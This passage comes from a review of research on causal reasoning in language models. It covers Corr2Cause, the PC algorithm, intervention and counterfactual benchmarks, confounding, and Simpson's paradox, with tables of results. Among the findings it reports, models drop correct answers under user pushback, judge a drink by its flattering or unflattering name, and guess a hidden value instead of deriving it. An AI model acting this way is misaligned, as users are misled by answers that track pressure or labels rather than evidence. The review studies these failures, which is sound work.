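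Setting B by hand would distinguish the three graphs, because it changes only C in the first, only A in the second, and both in the third. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* proposes an agent that uses the stated independences to narrow down the possible graphs, then uses interventions to choose between them. A fixed program, not the language model, checks the final hypothesis. In Corr2Cause, the model has only the premise and cannot intervene.

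### Scores in 2023

Jin and colleagues generated about 208,000 items from graphs of two to six variables. The correct answer is yes for only about 15% of the test items, so a model that always answers no is right about 85% of the time. The researchers therefore used F1 calculated on the yes answers, which gives such a model a score of 0.

None of the 17 models tested did well. The best was BART MNLI, a small model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, with an F1 of 0.33. GPT-4 scored 0.29, compared with 0.20 for random guessing, but that is only slightly better than the 0.26 for answering yes to every question, as one version of GPT-3 did.

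Fine-tuning on the training items greatly raised the scores. Jin and colleagues then changed the test items without changing the causal problem, by rewording the hypotheses or renaming the variables A, B and C to Z, Y and X.

| Fine-tuned model | Original test | Reworded hypotheses | Reversed alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large MNLI | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| GPT2-Large | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
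| GPT-3 Davinci | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.47 |

The models had evidently learned patterns in the wording and the letters. One possible pattern comes from the generator, which allows arrows only from earlier variables to later ones. If the letters follow that order, as they do in the published examples, no valid hypothesis has a later letter causing an earlier one. A model could learn to reject all such claims without reading the premise, but this rule would give wrong answers if the alphabet were reversed.

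These results are now mainly of historical interest. In 2026, Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model with no fine-tuning on the task, scored 0.73 on the original items, 0.72 with renamed variables and 0.75 with reworded hypotheses. It still made many mistakes, but they no longer depended on the variable names.

### The PC algorithm, step by step

The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, recovered Version A from weather records. It can also start from a list of independences, so it is the standard way to solve a Corr2Cause item. A five-variable item shows the steps that were unnecessary for Version A because it was so small. Its premise is that A is independent of B, B and D are independent given A and C, C and E are independent given A and B, and D and E are independent given A and C. The hypothesis is that A and C have a common effect.

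1. **Find the links.** The four stated independences remove four of the ten possible links and leave A–C, A–D, A–E, B–C, B–E and C–D.
2. **Find the common effects.** Look for two unlinked variables that share a neighbour. If the neighbour is not among the variables that make them independent, both arrows point to it. A and B are independent without any help from C or E, so A → C ← B and A → E ← B.
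3. **Work out what follows.** An arrow from D to C would make C a common effect of B and D, but those two become independent given A and C, which rules this out. So C → D. An arrow from D to A would then close a loop through C, so A → D.
4. **Check the hypothesis in every remaining graph.** Here only one graph remains, and D is a common effect of A and C. The answer is yes.

The rules in the third step are Meek's rules. When they leave a link undirected, both directions occur somewhere in the equivalence class.

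Qwen3.5-27B got this item wrong after reasoning in ordinary text for 47,000 characters. Every rule it needed is simple, but partway through it treated A as a common effect on a path where the common effect was E. That one mistake led it to delete the link between A and D, so it found no common effect of A and C and gave the wrong answer.

### Splitting the derivation into prompts

In December 2024, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried asking for one step at a time. In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, they divided the algorithm into eight subquestions and gave worked examples for each. They passed on only the answers needed for the next step, without the reasoning behind them. This method beat the other prompts on all five models they tested. Google's PaLM 2 improved most clearly, from an F1 of 0.30 with ordinary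 worked examples to 0.64.

PaLM 2's accuracy was close to 100% on problems with two to four variables and lower on those with five or six. The results on the small problems are weak evidence because all the test items with two or four variables have the answer no, so a model could get them right without finding the graph. Renaming the variables didn't lower accuracy, but Sgouritsa and colleagues renamed them only in the worked examples, not in the test items. The result still shows that PaLM 2 wasn't just matching letters between the examples and the test items.

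Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, gave reasoning models four prompts, one for each step above. A small program converted each reply into a standard format for the next prompt. Their baseline was a single prompt that also told the model to use the PC algorithm. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.66 with the single prompt and 0.84 with the four prompts, and DeepSeek-R1 improved from 0.65 to 0.80.

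The intermediate replies show where the errors occurred. Both models had F1 scores of 1.00 for finding the links and 0.99 for finding the common effects. o3-mini scored 0.95 for the arrows from Meek's rules and 0.84 for the final answers, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.90 and 0.80. These scores measure different things, so the decline is only a rough guide. Later steps also inherit mistakes from earlier ones.

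An ordinary model, Llama 3.3 70B, had trouble even with the links. A single independence statement is enough to remove a link, but Llama often needed several about the same pair before it did so. On about 100 premises where Llama had made at least one such mistake, a reasoning model built from it made none. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar attribute this success to the reasoning model's repeated rechecking of links. Rechecking uses more tokens, however, and splitting the problem into four prompts raised the number used per item from about 4,000 to 11,000 for o3-mini and from about 8,000 to more than 25,000 for DeepSeek-R1.

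### Writing down the possible graphs

Splitting the work also gives a model more text and more turns, so the improvement might have little to do with the graph. Sun, Nogueira and colleagues tested this directly in *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (September 2026). A CPDAG, the usual summary of an equivalence class, has an arrow where all the graphs in the class share a direction and a plain line where they differ. For the chain-or-common-cause premise, it would be A – B – C.

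In this method, the model first fills in a form with the links, the independent pairs, the common effects, and the directed and undirected links. It then receives the form back and checks the hypothesis against it. The model does both steps without using another program to solve the problem. The baseline prompt also explains the PC algorithm in detail and states that a hypothesis must hold in every possible graph, but with that prompt the model answers in one turn.

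| Model | PC instructions, one turn | Explicit graph summary |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.392 | 0.596 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, average of three runs | 0.775 | 0.865 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.854 | 0.886 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.854 | 0.874 |

The improvement for Qwen3.5-27B ranged from 0.04 to 0.13 across runs, and the smallest was not statistically significant. The other rows each report a single run. Models with strong baselines gained little.

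Splitting the task into two turns did not help by itself. In a separate single run, Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.730 with the baseline prompt and 0.864 with the graph summary, but only 0.676 when it wrote its first-turn analysis as free text instead, mostly because it answered yes too often. Providing the vocabulary of graph summaries was not enough either. A related model that received the instructions about graph summaries but did not have to write one scored 0.745, slightly below its baseline of 0.759.

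Sun and colleagues also checked whether the model uses the graph it has written. They showed it only a graph and a hypothesis, then replaced the correct graph with another valid one for which the opposite answer was right. The model changed its answer accordingly in 173 of 192 cases. Listing the same graph's contents in a different order changed only two answers. This is good evidence that the model bases its answer on the graph.

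Building the graph was harder for the model than reading it. On 128 items, replacing the model's own graphs with correct ones raised accuracy from 93.0% to 96.9%. All of the gain came from six items for which the model had produced no usable graph.

The summary generally helped more on problems with more variables. It improved F1 by 0.05 on five-variable items and 0.12 on six-variable items. In pilot tests on random graphs with seven variables, the baseline scored 0.28 and the summary raised this to 0.92. On eight-variable graphs derived from the Asia medical network, with its names removed, the summary raised the score from 0.09 to 0.60. These larger graphs are not part of Corr2Cause, so memorised items can't explain the success on them. Qwen3.5-27B evidently had the necessary rules, since it applied them once it had a place to record the results.

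The progress since 2023 is partly due to better prompts. GPT-4 scored 0.29 on a plain question, while all the reasoning models above were given the PC algorithm in their instructions. When Sun and colleagues removed those instructions, Qwen3.5-27B's score with the graph summary fell from 0.86 to 0.36. Correctly applying a procedure to variables named only by letters is formal causal inference, but a model that needs the procedure spelled out has not shown that it would choose that procedure on its own.

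### Updating a graph after an intervention

Corr2Cause contains no interventions. *Evaluating Interventional Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Kasetty, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) isolates reasoning about interventions by stating the causal graph and leaving out all numbers. A prompt might say that A causes B and B causes C, that these are the only causal relations, and that someone sets B from outside. It would then ask whether changing A still changes C. The correct answer is no, because the intervention cuts the arrow from A to B, although B still affects C.

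Kasetty and colleagues used this chain, a single link A → B, and a common cause with arrows from A to B and C. An answer counted only if the model also described the relation correctly before the intervention. Otherwise, a model that missed an arrow could get credit for answering that nothing had changed.

When the variables were named with random letters, GPT-4-turbo's accuracy ranged from 93% to 100%, depending on the graph and which variable the intervention set. GPT-4o ranged from 87% to 100% and GPT-4 from 78% to 100%. GPT-3.5 ranged from 36% to 87%, and the small model Llama 3.1 8B was also unreliable. Repeating the stated arrows would give wrong answers wherever the intervention had cut a link, but the three GPT-4 models did about as well on those questions as on the others.

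Kasetty and colleagues then used variable names from the Tübingen collection of cause-effect pairs. If altitude causes temperature and someone sets the temperature, altitude no longer affects it. A model that relied on the familiar fact instead of the altered graph would get this wrong. A third set of prompts paired unrelated names, as in "age causes temperature".

For the single link, GPT-4 scored 100% with all three kinds of name. GPT-4o scored 100% with letters, 93% with familiar pairs and 73% with unrelated names, and GPT-4-turbo scored 93%, 80% and 73%. Kasetty and colleagues found no sign that the GPT models relied purely on memorised relations. Each percentage comes from only 15 choices of names, so 93% and 73% differ by three answers.

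In the common-cause graph with an intervention on A, familiar names lowered GPT-4-turbo's accuracy from 96% with letters to 62%. A typical prompt in that set states that age causes both altitude and temperature, with no other causal relations. Because altitude affects temperature in the real world, a model might add an arrow between them. If so, the letters were easier because the model had no prior associations between them.

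In the first version of the paper, from April 2024, Kasetty and colleagues reached a more cautious conclusion. They compared familiar names with names that reversed some known causal relations. On the single link, GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 90% to 57%, and they warned that the models "remain sensitive to distracting factors". The later version replaced the reversed names with unrelated ones and dropped this warning from its abstract. The two versions are compatible, because a model can update a graph of letters correctly and still make mistakes when the stated graph contradicts familiar causal relations.

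### Inferring a hidden value

The premise of every problem so far contains all the information needed to solve it. Counterfactuals often also require abduction, which means inferring a hidden factor, such as the sprinkler's blocked nozzle, from what actually happened.

Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, argue that many supposed tests of counterfactual reasoning, including CounterBench, don't require a model to infer hidden factors from the original result. With no hidden factors, a model can change the input and solve the problem again from the beginning. They therefore wrote problems that can't be solved without using the original result.

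One of them is about an office lunch. Catering trays cost $68 each, less a 14% discount on the food, plus an unstated service fee per tray. Six trays come to $353.88. How much would 11 trays have cost?

- **Abduction:** six trays of food cost 6 × 68 × 0.86 = $350.88. The remaining $3.00 must be fees, so the fee is $0.50 per tray.
- **Intervention:** change the number of trays to 11 and keep the fee the same.
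- **Prediction:** 11 × 68 × 0.86 + 11 × 0.50 = $648.78.

The interventional version of the question states the fee, so the model doesn't need the $353.88. GPT-4o answered 93.1% of such questions correctly when the prompt gave the hidden value and 68.6% when it did not. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 95.1% to 82.2%. The rest of the arithmetic is almost identical, so the drop mostly reflects the extra step of working out the hidden value.

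Most of the problems are short computer programs. The model sees the code, one input and the resulting output, but not the value of a hidden variable. It must work out what the output could have been with a different input. Reasoning models such as o4-mini were nearly perfect when the prompt revealed the hidden value. Vashishtha and colleagues write that these models got less than half of the counterfactuals right, but their detailed results support this only for programs with three hidden values:

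| Model | One hidden value, short program | One hidden value, long program | One hidden value, loop | Three hidden values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.6% | 32.9% | 4.4% | 41.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60.6% | 59.0% | 46.9% | 58.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 54.9% | 73.0% | 58.5% | 41.3% |
| o4-mini | 76.2% | 90.2% | 74.4% | 42.3% |

With one hidden value, o4-mini was right in 74% to 90% of cases. A program's difficulty depends on more than the number of hidden values. GPT-4o did best with three, and it almost always failed on loops, where a model has to follow many repetitions without running the code.

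In their written reasoning, the models avoided abduction in several ways. Some tried one hidden value after another instead of working backwards from the output. Others got lost in unnecessary cases. In one example, the model wrote that the problem was too complex and assumed that the hidden number was 3. Larger versions of Qwen2.5 calculated more accurately but were not consistently better at planning the three steps, according to ratings by o4-mini.

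Training can improve the planning. Vashishtha and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B on short programs with one hidden value, rewarding correct answers. Its accuracy on programs with three hidden values, which were not in its training set, rose from 17.9% to 36.3%. It also improved on word problems like the office lunch. Training it to imitate a stronger model's solutions helped with programs like those in the training set, but not with the word problems.

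More recent models still make mistakes on counterfactuals. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best of six models on open-ended questions, but that all six were far from perfect. Those questions require tracing consequences across many interacting mechanisms, so the result doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 would find the catering fee. A good reasoning model can clearly infer one hidden value, but it's not yet known whether the newest models can reliably infer several.

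### When the premise leaves the answer open

Sometimes abduction leaves more than one possibility. Suppose a program multiplies its input by a hidden whole number from 2 to 8 and returns the remainder after dividing by 6. An input of 2 gave an output of 4, so the hidden number was 2, 5 or 8. With an input of 3, the output would have been 0 if the number was 2 or 8, and 3 if it was 5. The right answer is therefore "0 or 3".

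The percentages in the table count only responses with exactly the right set of answers. Vashishtha and colleagues also calculated an F1 score, which gives partial credit. On the short programs, GPT-4o had an F1 of 50.6 out of 100 but an exact score of only 25.6%, and even o4-mini had an F1 of 91.1 and an exact score of 76.2%. The models often found some of the possible answers and missed others, or added wrong ones. The prompt may have caused some of these errors, because the published version with three hidden values doesn't say what range they come from, and a wider range can allow more answers.

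Corr2Cause involves the same difficulty, but its scoring partly hides it. The correct answer is "no" both when a hypothesis is false in every possible graph and when it is true in only some of them, so a correct "no" does not show that a model can distinguish the two cases.

Wrongly saying yes is more informative, because it often means that the model has settled on one plausible graph and overlooked the others. Judging from its published scores, GPT-4 said yes to about a third of the invalid hypotheses in 2023. With the baseline prompt, Qwen3.5-27B said yes to 27 of 982, or just under 3%. It missed 61 of the 180 valid hypotheses, which suggests that failing to complete the derivation was now a bigger problem than jumping to conclusions. But the prompt had told it to consider every graph in the class, which ordinary questions don't do.

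Results on clinical cases are less favourable. *ClinDet-Bench* (2026) reports that models often gave a judgement when the missing information could still have changed it. They also declined to judge when every possible value of the missing information led to the same conclusion. Premature judgements were the more common error, but prompts that reduced them made the models decline more often when they could have answered.

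## Confounding in realistic questions

The generators behind CLadder and Corr2Cause fix every common cause in advance, and their prompts rule out any others. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a drug works or an advertisement increased sales usually has a few figures and no guarantee that they account for every common cause. A good answer then depends on how people came to take the drug or see the advertisement.

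### A treatment that looks harmful

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients, half of them severely ill, and its doctors give a treatment mainly to the severe cases.

| Severity | Treated patients who recovered | Untreated patients who recovered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 90 of 100 (90%) | 340 of 400 (85%) | +5 points |
| Severe | 200 of 400 (50%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | +10 points |
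| All | 290 of 500 (58%) | 380 of 500 (76%) | −18 points |

The treatment looks harmful overall but helps in both groups, which makes this a case of Simpson's paradox. Severity is a confounder, because it affects both who gets the treatment and who recovers. Four fifths of the treated patients were severely ill, compared with one fifth of the untreated. If severity is the only confounder, adjusting for it gives the effect of the treatment:

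P(recovery | do(treatment)) = 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.70

P(recovery | do(no treatment)) = 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.625

The treatment therefore raises the chance of recovery by 7.5 percentage points.

An analyst cannot tell from the reversal alone which figures to trust. Suppose the two rows were patients without and with a complication that the treatment can cause. The complications would then be part of the treatment's effect, and if there were no confounding, the overall figure of −18 points would be correct. A model that has only learned to split the data whenever there is a reversal would get this version wrong.

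*Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (January 2026) includes a question where splitting the data into groups does make sense. In it, a university department admits a smaller share of applicants than another overall, but a larger share of both its science and its humanities applicants. Applicants choose their field before the department decides, so the field cannot be a result of the decision.

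### When nobody recorded severity

Without the severity column, the table shows only that 58% of treated patients and 76% of untreated patients recovered. These rates are consistent with very different effects. The treatment helps if severity influenced both treatment and recovery as in the full table, but it lowers the chance of recovery by 18 points if the doctors assigned it at random.

The records do limit how large the treatment's effect could be in either direction. Of the treated patients, 290 recovered, and nobody knows how the 500 untreated patients would have done with the treatment. If everyone had received it, between 290 and 790 patients would have recovered. If nobody had, between 380 and 880 would have. The effect is therefore between −59 and +41 percentage points.

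Neither a language model nor a statistician can recover the 7.5 points from these records, however the question is worded and however much they reason. This limit follows from the Causal Hierarchy Theorem.

There are ways to deal with this confounding, but each needs extra information. Assigning the treatment at random would make the groups comparable without anyone measuring severity. *Debiasing Large Language Models via Adaptive Causal Prompting with Sketch-of-Thought* (2026) describes another method, the front-door criterion. Suppose the treatment works only by raising the level of an enzyme, the hospital recorded that level, and severity affects it only by determining who gets treated. An analyst could then estimate how the treatment changes the enzyme level and how that level changes recovery, and combine the two estimates.

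Without such information, an analyst can still ask how strong a hidden confounder would have to be. One measure is the E-value, the smallest risk ratio that the confounder would need with both the treatment and the outcome to explain the whole association. For an observed risk ratio RR above 1, the formula is:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

In the hospital, untreated patients recovered 76/58 ≈ 1.31 times as often as treated ones, which gives an E-value of about 1.95. Severity is a strong enough confounder that it could account for this difference, because mild cases were four times as common among the untreated and, without treatment, recovered about 2.1 times as often as severe ones. But an E-value cannot show whether a confounder that strong exists.

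A model therefore answers well if it declines to estimate the effect and explains that the severity column is missing. Calling the treatment harmful overlooks the confounding.

### Asking about confounders, and not asking

Models can discuss hidden confounders when a prompt raises the subject. In *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference*, Xiang, Zhang and Feng (2026) gave four models the main details of four published medical studies. ChatGPT-5 mini, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro calculated all 11 E-values correctly without being given the formula, while DeepSeek V3 was off by up to 0.23.

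All four also suggested plausible confounders that the studies had not measured. This was easier than the task Sheth and colleagues set, where the model had to find the variable they had removed. The prompt told the model to act as an expert in causal inference and asked for three unmeasured confounders, so the test doesn't show whether a model would mention unmeasured confounding without being asked.

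Kıcıman and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to act as a business advisor to a toy shop. The shop's sales rose from $10,000 in November to $13,000 in December, after it bought a new advertisement, and fell back to $10,100 in January. GPT-4 replied that the holiday season might explain the rise. It recommended splitting the audience in February and showing each half a different advertisement.

The owner then reported doing this, but had shown the old advertisement in a newspaper and the new one online. Customers who saw the new one bought $6,000 of toys, while those who saw the old one bought $4,500. GPT-4 subtracted the new advertisement's extra cost of $1,000 from the difference, concluded that profit had risen by $500, and advised continuing with the new advertisement.

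The two audiences may have differed in size and in interest in toys. If 6,000 people saw the new online advertisement and 3,000 saw the old newspaper one, the new one brought in $1.00 per person and the old one $1.50. Since each advertisement ran in only one place, no calculation could separate its effect from that of its audience, and GPT-4 should have said so. GPT-4 also treated the whole $1,500 of extra sales as profit, ignoring what the toys cost the shop.

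This is a single conversation with an old model, but the situation is realistic. The owner seems to have followed GPT-4's own advice, which may have made the flaw easier to miss.

*Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of hints more systematically. Its benchmark covers 15 kinds of statistical pitfall, including Simpson's paradox, with five questions for each and simulated datasets of more than 500 records. The easiest question about Simpson's paradox names the confounder and asks the model to adjust for it, while the hardest asks only whether the treatment affects the outcome. GPT-4o marked the answers against a rubric. On 150 answers, its marks differed from those of three statistics students by an average of 11% of the maximum mark.

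Across all the pitfalls, the best of ten models, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 61% on the easiest questions and 18% on the hardest when it read the data directly. When it could write a program to analyse the data, it scored 57% and 33%. Programs helped particularly with questions about confounding and selection, where GPT-4.1's score rose from 17% to 47%. The tests with programs are closer to how people now use chatbots for data analysis, though all ten models are at least a year and a half old.

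Du and colleagues also changed the name of a drink while keeping the data the same. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash called it beneficial when it was named "HealthPlus" and harmful when it was named "UltraSugar", regardless of what the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called it beneficial in all four combinations of name and data, including the two where the data showed it was harmful.

Familiarity with a paradox can also lead a model to a wrong answer. Given real figures on research grants in the Netherlands, the models attributed the difference between men's and women's success rates to gender bias or Simpson's paradox. A closer statistical analysis supported neither explanation.

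### When the user wants a plan

People often ask for a recommendation rather than an assessment of the evidence. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) tested whether such requests make models less likely to show "causal caution", Okumura's term for warning that a correlation does not establish a cause.

The study used six business scenarios about adopting generative AI. In one, consultants who had adopted AI tools took 40% less time to write reports, but the firm might have changed its procedures at the same time. Each scenario had an academic prompt, which asked whether the data showed a causal effect, and a practical one, which asked for help with a decision. Each of four models answered every prompt ten times, giving 480 responses.

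Claude Opus 4.7, itself one of the four models, scored the responses from 0 to 3. A response got 0 for treating the correlation as causal, 1 for a vague reservation, 2 for naming a specific alternative explanation, and 3 for explaining what comparison would be needed, such as a control group. A score of at least 2 counted as cautious. Okumura scored 50 responses without seeing the automatic scores and agreed with 90% of them.

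| Model | Cautious, academic prompt | Cautious, practical prompt | Cautious after a request to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 of 60 | 10 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 60 of 60 | 11 of 60 | 59 of 60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60 of 60 | 10 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 of 60 | 4 of 60 | 44 of 60 |

The last column comes from a second run of the practical prompts. The models' first answers were about as incautious as before. Okumura then added one sentence: "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." This sentence doesn't mention a specific confounder, so the models had to think of alternative explanations themselves.

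Okumura concludes that the models' tendency to be helpful suppresses caution they can express. The prompts support a narrower conclusion, because the academic and practical ones differed in more than purpose. The academic prompts explicitly asked for a causal assessment, and five of the six practical prompts left out the statistics. In one of those five, a supervisor has ordered a department to adopt AI, and the user asks how to draw up a plan. A model that answers with a plan hasn't mistaken a correlation for a cause, because the prompt contains no correlation.

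The remaining practical prompt repeated the 40% figure and asked how to judge whether to adopt AI. Of the 40 responses to it, 34 were cautious, compared with 1 of 200 for the other five prompts. It was also the only one that asked for a judgement, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the missing figures from that of the request for a plan. Repeating the figures in every prompt and varying only the request would separate the two effects.

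The practical prompts resemble real requests, and the models are from 2026. But all the scenarios concern AI in business, and all the prompts were in Japanese. The results show that these models can usually check the causal assumption behind a plan when asked, but seldom do so otherwise.

### Spotting the flaw and still agreeing

A warning is little use if the model still endorses the claim. *CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) examined this with 5,147 short scenarios from fields such as medicine, finance and sport. In one, golfers who use a certain brand of ball score better, but they also have more experience and train harder. A good answer identifies the confounding, asks whether anyone compared players of similar skill, and does not conclude that the ball improves scores.

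Five models identified the flaw in 77% to 91% of 1,000 such cases. In about half of all cases, they identified it but gave a final answer that did not reflect it. These were older models, the newest being Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The models look better on a separate set of 1,360 cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted only 1.5% of the tempting but unsupported causal claims in that set, although in 55% of the 1,000 cases it identified a flaw that its final answer failed to reflect. GPT-5.2, which was not among the five models in the first test, accepted 3.7% of the claims. The gap between Claude's two results is so large that the choice of cases or the scoring probably explains much of it.

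Geng and colleagues included valid claims, for example from randomised trials, so that a model that rejected every causal claim would do no better than one that accepted every claim. In a balanced set of 100 cases, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both rejected all the invalid claims, but GPT-5.2 accepted 90% of the valid ones and Claude only 60%.

Many models also abandoned correct answers when challenged. On 304 cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 96.7% to 27.3% after a challenge to its first answer, while GPT-5.2's fell only from 87.8% to 84.5%. The challenge resembles a user disagreeing in conversation. The scenarios are tidier than real reports because students and language models wrote them to contain either one particular flaw or a valid design.

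### Similar questions, opposite answers

A model might also judge a causal claim by its resemblance to claims it has seen before. *CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) presents a test designed to penalise this. It pairs questions about the same three events that have similar wording but opposite answers.

In one pair of questions, a model should answer no when asked whether more umbrella sales will cause traffic jams during the monsoon, and yes when asked whether the monsoon will increase both. In another pair, about typing practice, typing speed and a city's budget week, the answers are reversed because practice improves speed and budget week affects neither. These questions contrast a confounder with a direct link, and two other sets do the same for chains and common effects.

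Wang and colleagues put one question from each pair in the training data and the other in the test. They compared four versions of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, on 1,000 test questions per set:

| Training | Confounder | Chain | Common effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 52.9% | 61.2% | 62.9% |
| Answers only | 52.4% | 63.9% | 65.5% |
| Written reasoning and answers | 89.2% | 69.0% | 85.6% |
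| Reasoning gradually removed from the training target | 90.0% | 75.7% | 84.9% |

In the last version, training gradually stopped rewarding the model for reproducing the written reasoning but continued to reward correct answers. Chains were the only case where this was clearly better than ordinary training on reasoning. When Wang and colleagues put the same irrelevant text before the reasoning in every training example, average accuracy fell by 9 percentage points with this version and by 16 with ordinary training on reasoning.

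Wang and colleagues argue that the model did poorly after training on answers alone because it relied on resemblance. But a model that copied the answer from the matching training question would have scored 0%, and this one scored 52% to 66%. Those scores are close to its scores without extra training, so it seems to have learned very little from the answers.

A model could also get these high scores without understanding confounding. In every pair of the budget-week kind, one of the three events is unrelated to the other two, so a model can find the answer by checking whether all three events are related and which type of question it has been asked. The written reasoning makes that distinction explicit during training.

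CausalFlip also gives no numbers and does not state the causal graph, so a model needs causal knowledge about umbrellas and traffic. It is better suited to comparing training methods than to predicting how a chatbot would handle a user's data. Wang and colleagues tested only one other small model besides Llama. They did not give it the reasoning-based training, and it scored 50% to 53%.

### Several questions about one passage

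Sometimes the text states the causes, and the difficulty is using them faithfully. In *METER*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote three multiple-choice questions about each of 4,145 passages: what caused an event, what a new action would do, and what would have happened if something had been different. One passage describes a patient with a blocked artery, and its questions cover the cause of the reduced blood flow, the effect of reopening the artery, and whether earlier detection would have limited the damage.

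Using the same passage for all three questions makes the levels easier to compare than in CLadder. Li and colleagues also kept only causal links that three models had failed to recognise without the passage, so recall alone should not be enough to answer the questions.

| Without worked examples | Cause | New action | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% | 81.9% | 73.1% |
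| Qwen3-4B | 87.0% | 53.5% | 43.3% |
| People | 95.8% | 92.8% | 91.0% |

Worked examples raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on counterfactuals to 77.5%, still well below people's. Some of the drop between levels may come from the answer key, because its answers about causes came from existing annotations, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rest and people checked them.

There were four kinds of wrong option, so a model's wrong answers reveal what kind of mistake it made. The table shows Gemini 3 Flash's errors.

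| Type of wrong answer | Cause (424 errors) | New action (953 errors) | Counterfactual (1,395 errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True but irrelevant fact | 45.6% | 21.4% | 16.5% |
| Claim without support in the passage | 28.9% | 45.9% | 50.5% |
| Contradicts the passage or question | 12.0% | 18.1% | 26.3% |
| Cause and effect reversed | 13.6% | 14.6% | 6.7% |

The share of irrelevant facts falls mainly because the other errors increase much more. Irrelevant facts account for about 193, 204 and then 230 errors, while unsupported claims rise from about 122 to 438 and then 705. In the blocked artery example, one unsupported claim is that reopening the artery would reduce mortality by 50%, a figure that isn't in the passage. Adding the relevant evidence to the prompt as a separate item raised accuracy by 2.5 to 4.6 points.

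METER's questions resemble those people might ask a chatbot about a medical report or a news story. But its passages state or imply the relevant causes, so it does not test whether a model notices a confounder the passage leaves out.

An accurate passage can also mislead if it describes a different setting. In *EconCausal*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2025) asked 19 models to predict the results of published economics and finance studies, such as whether a higher subsidy increases the number of people who take out insurance. In one task, the prompt also gave the result of a related study from another setting. Average accuracy was about 75%, but it fell to 44% when the two studies had found different kinds of effect. On those questions, the models did 11.5 points better without the related study. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on them, at 81%, while GPT-5.2 scored 48%.

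The models also did poorly when a study found no significant effect, predicting that result only 19% of the time. The dataset contains few such results, so a model that always predicts an effect can still get a high overall score. Lee and colleagues note that they tested whether models can predict published findings, not whether models can judge if a study has dealt with confounding. Some of the studies are decades old, so a model may also have memorized their findings.
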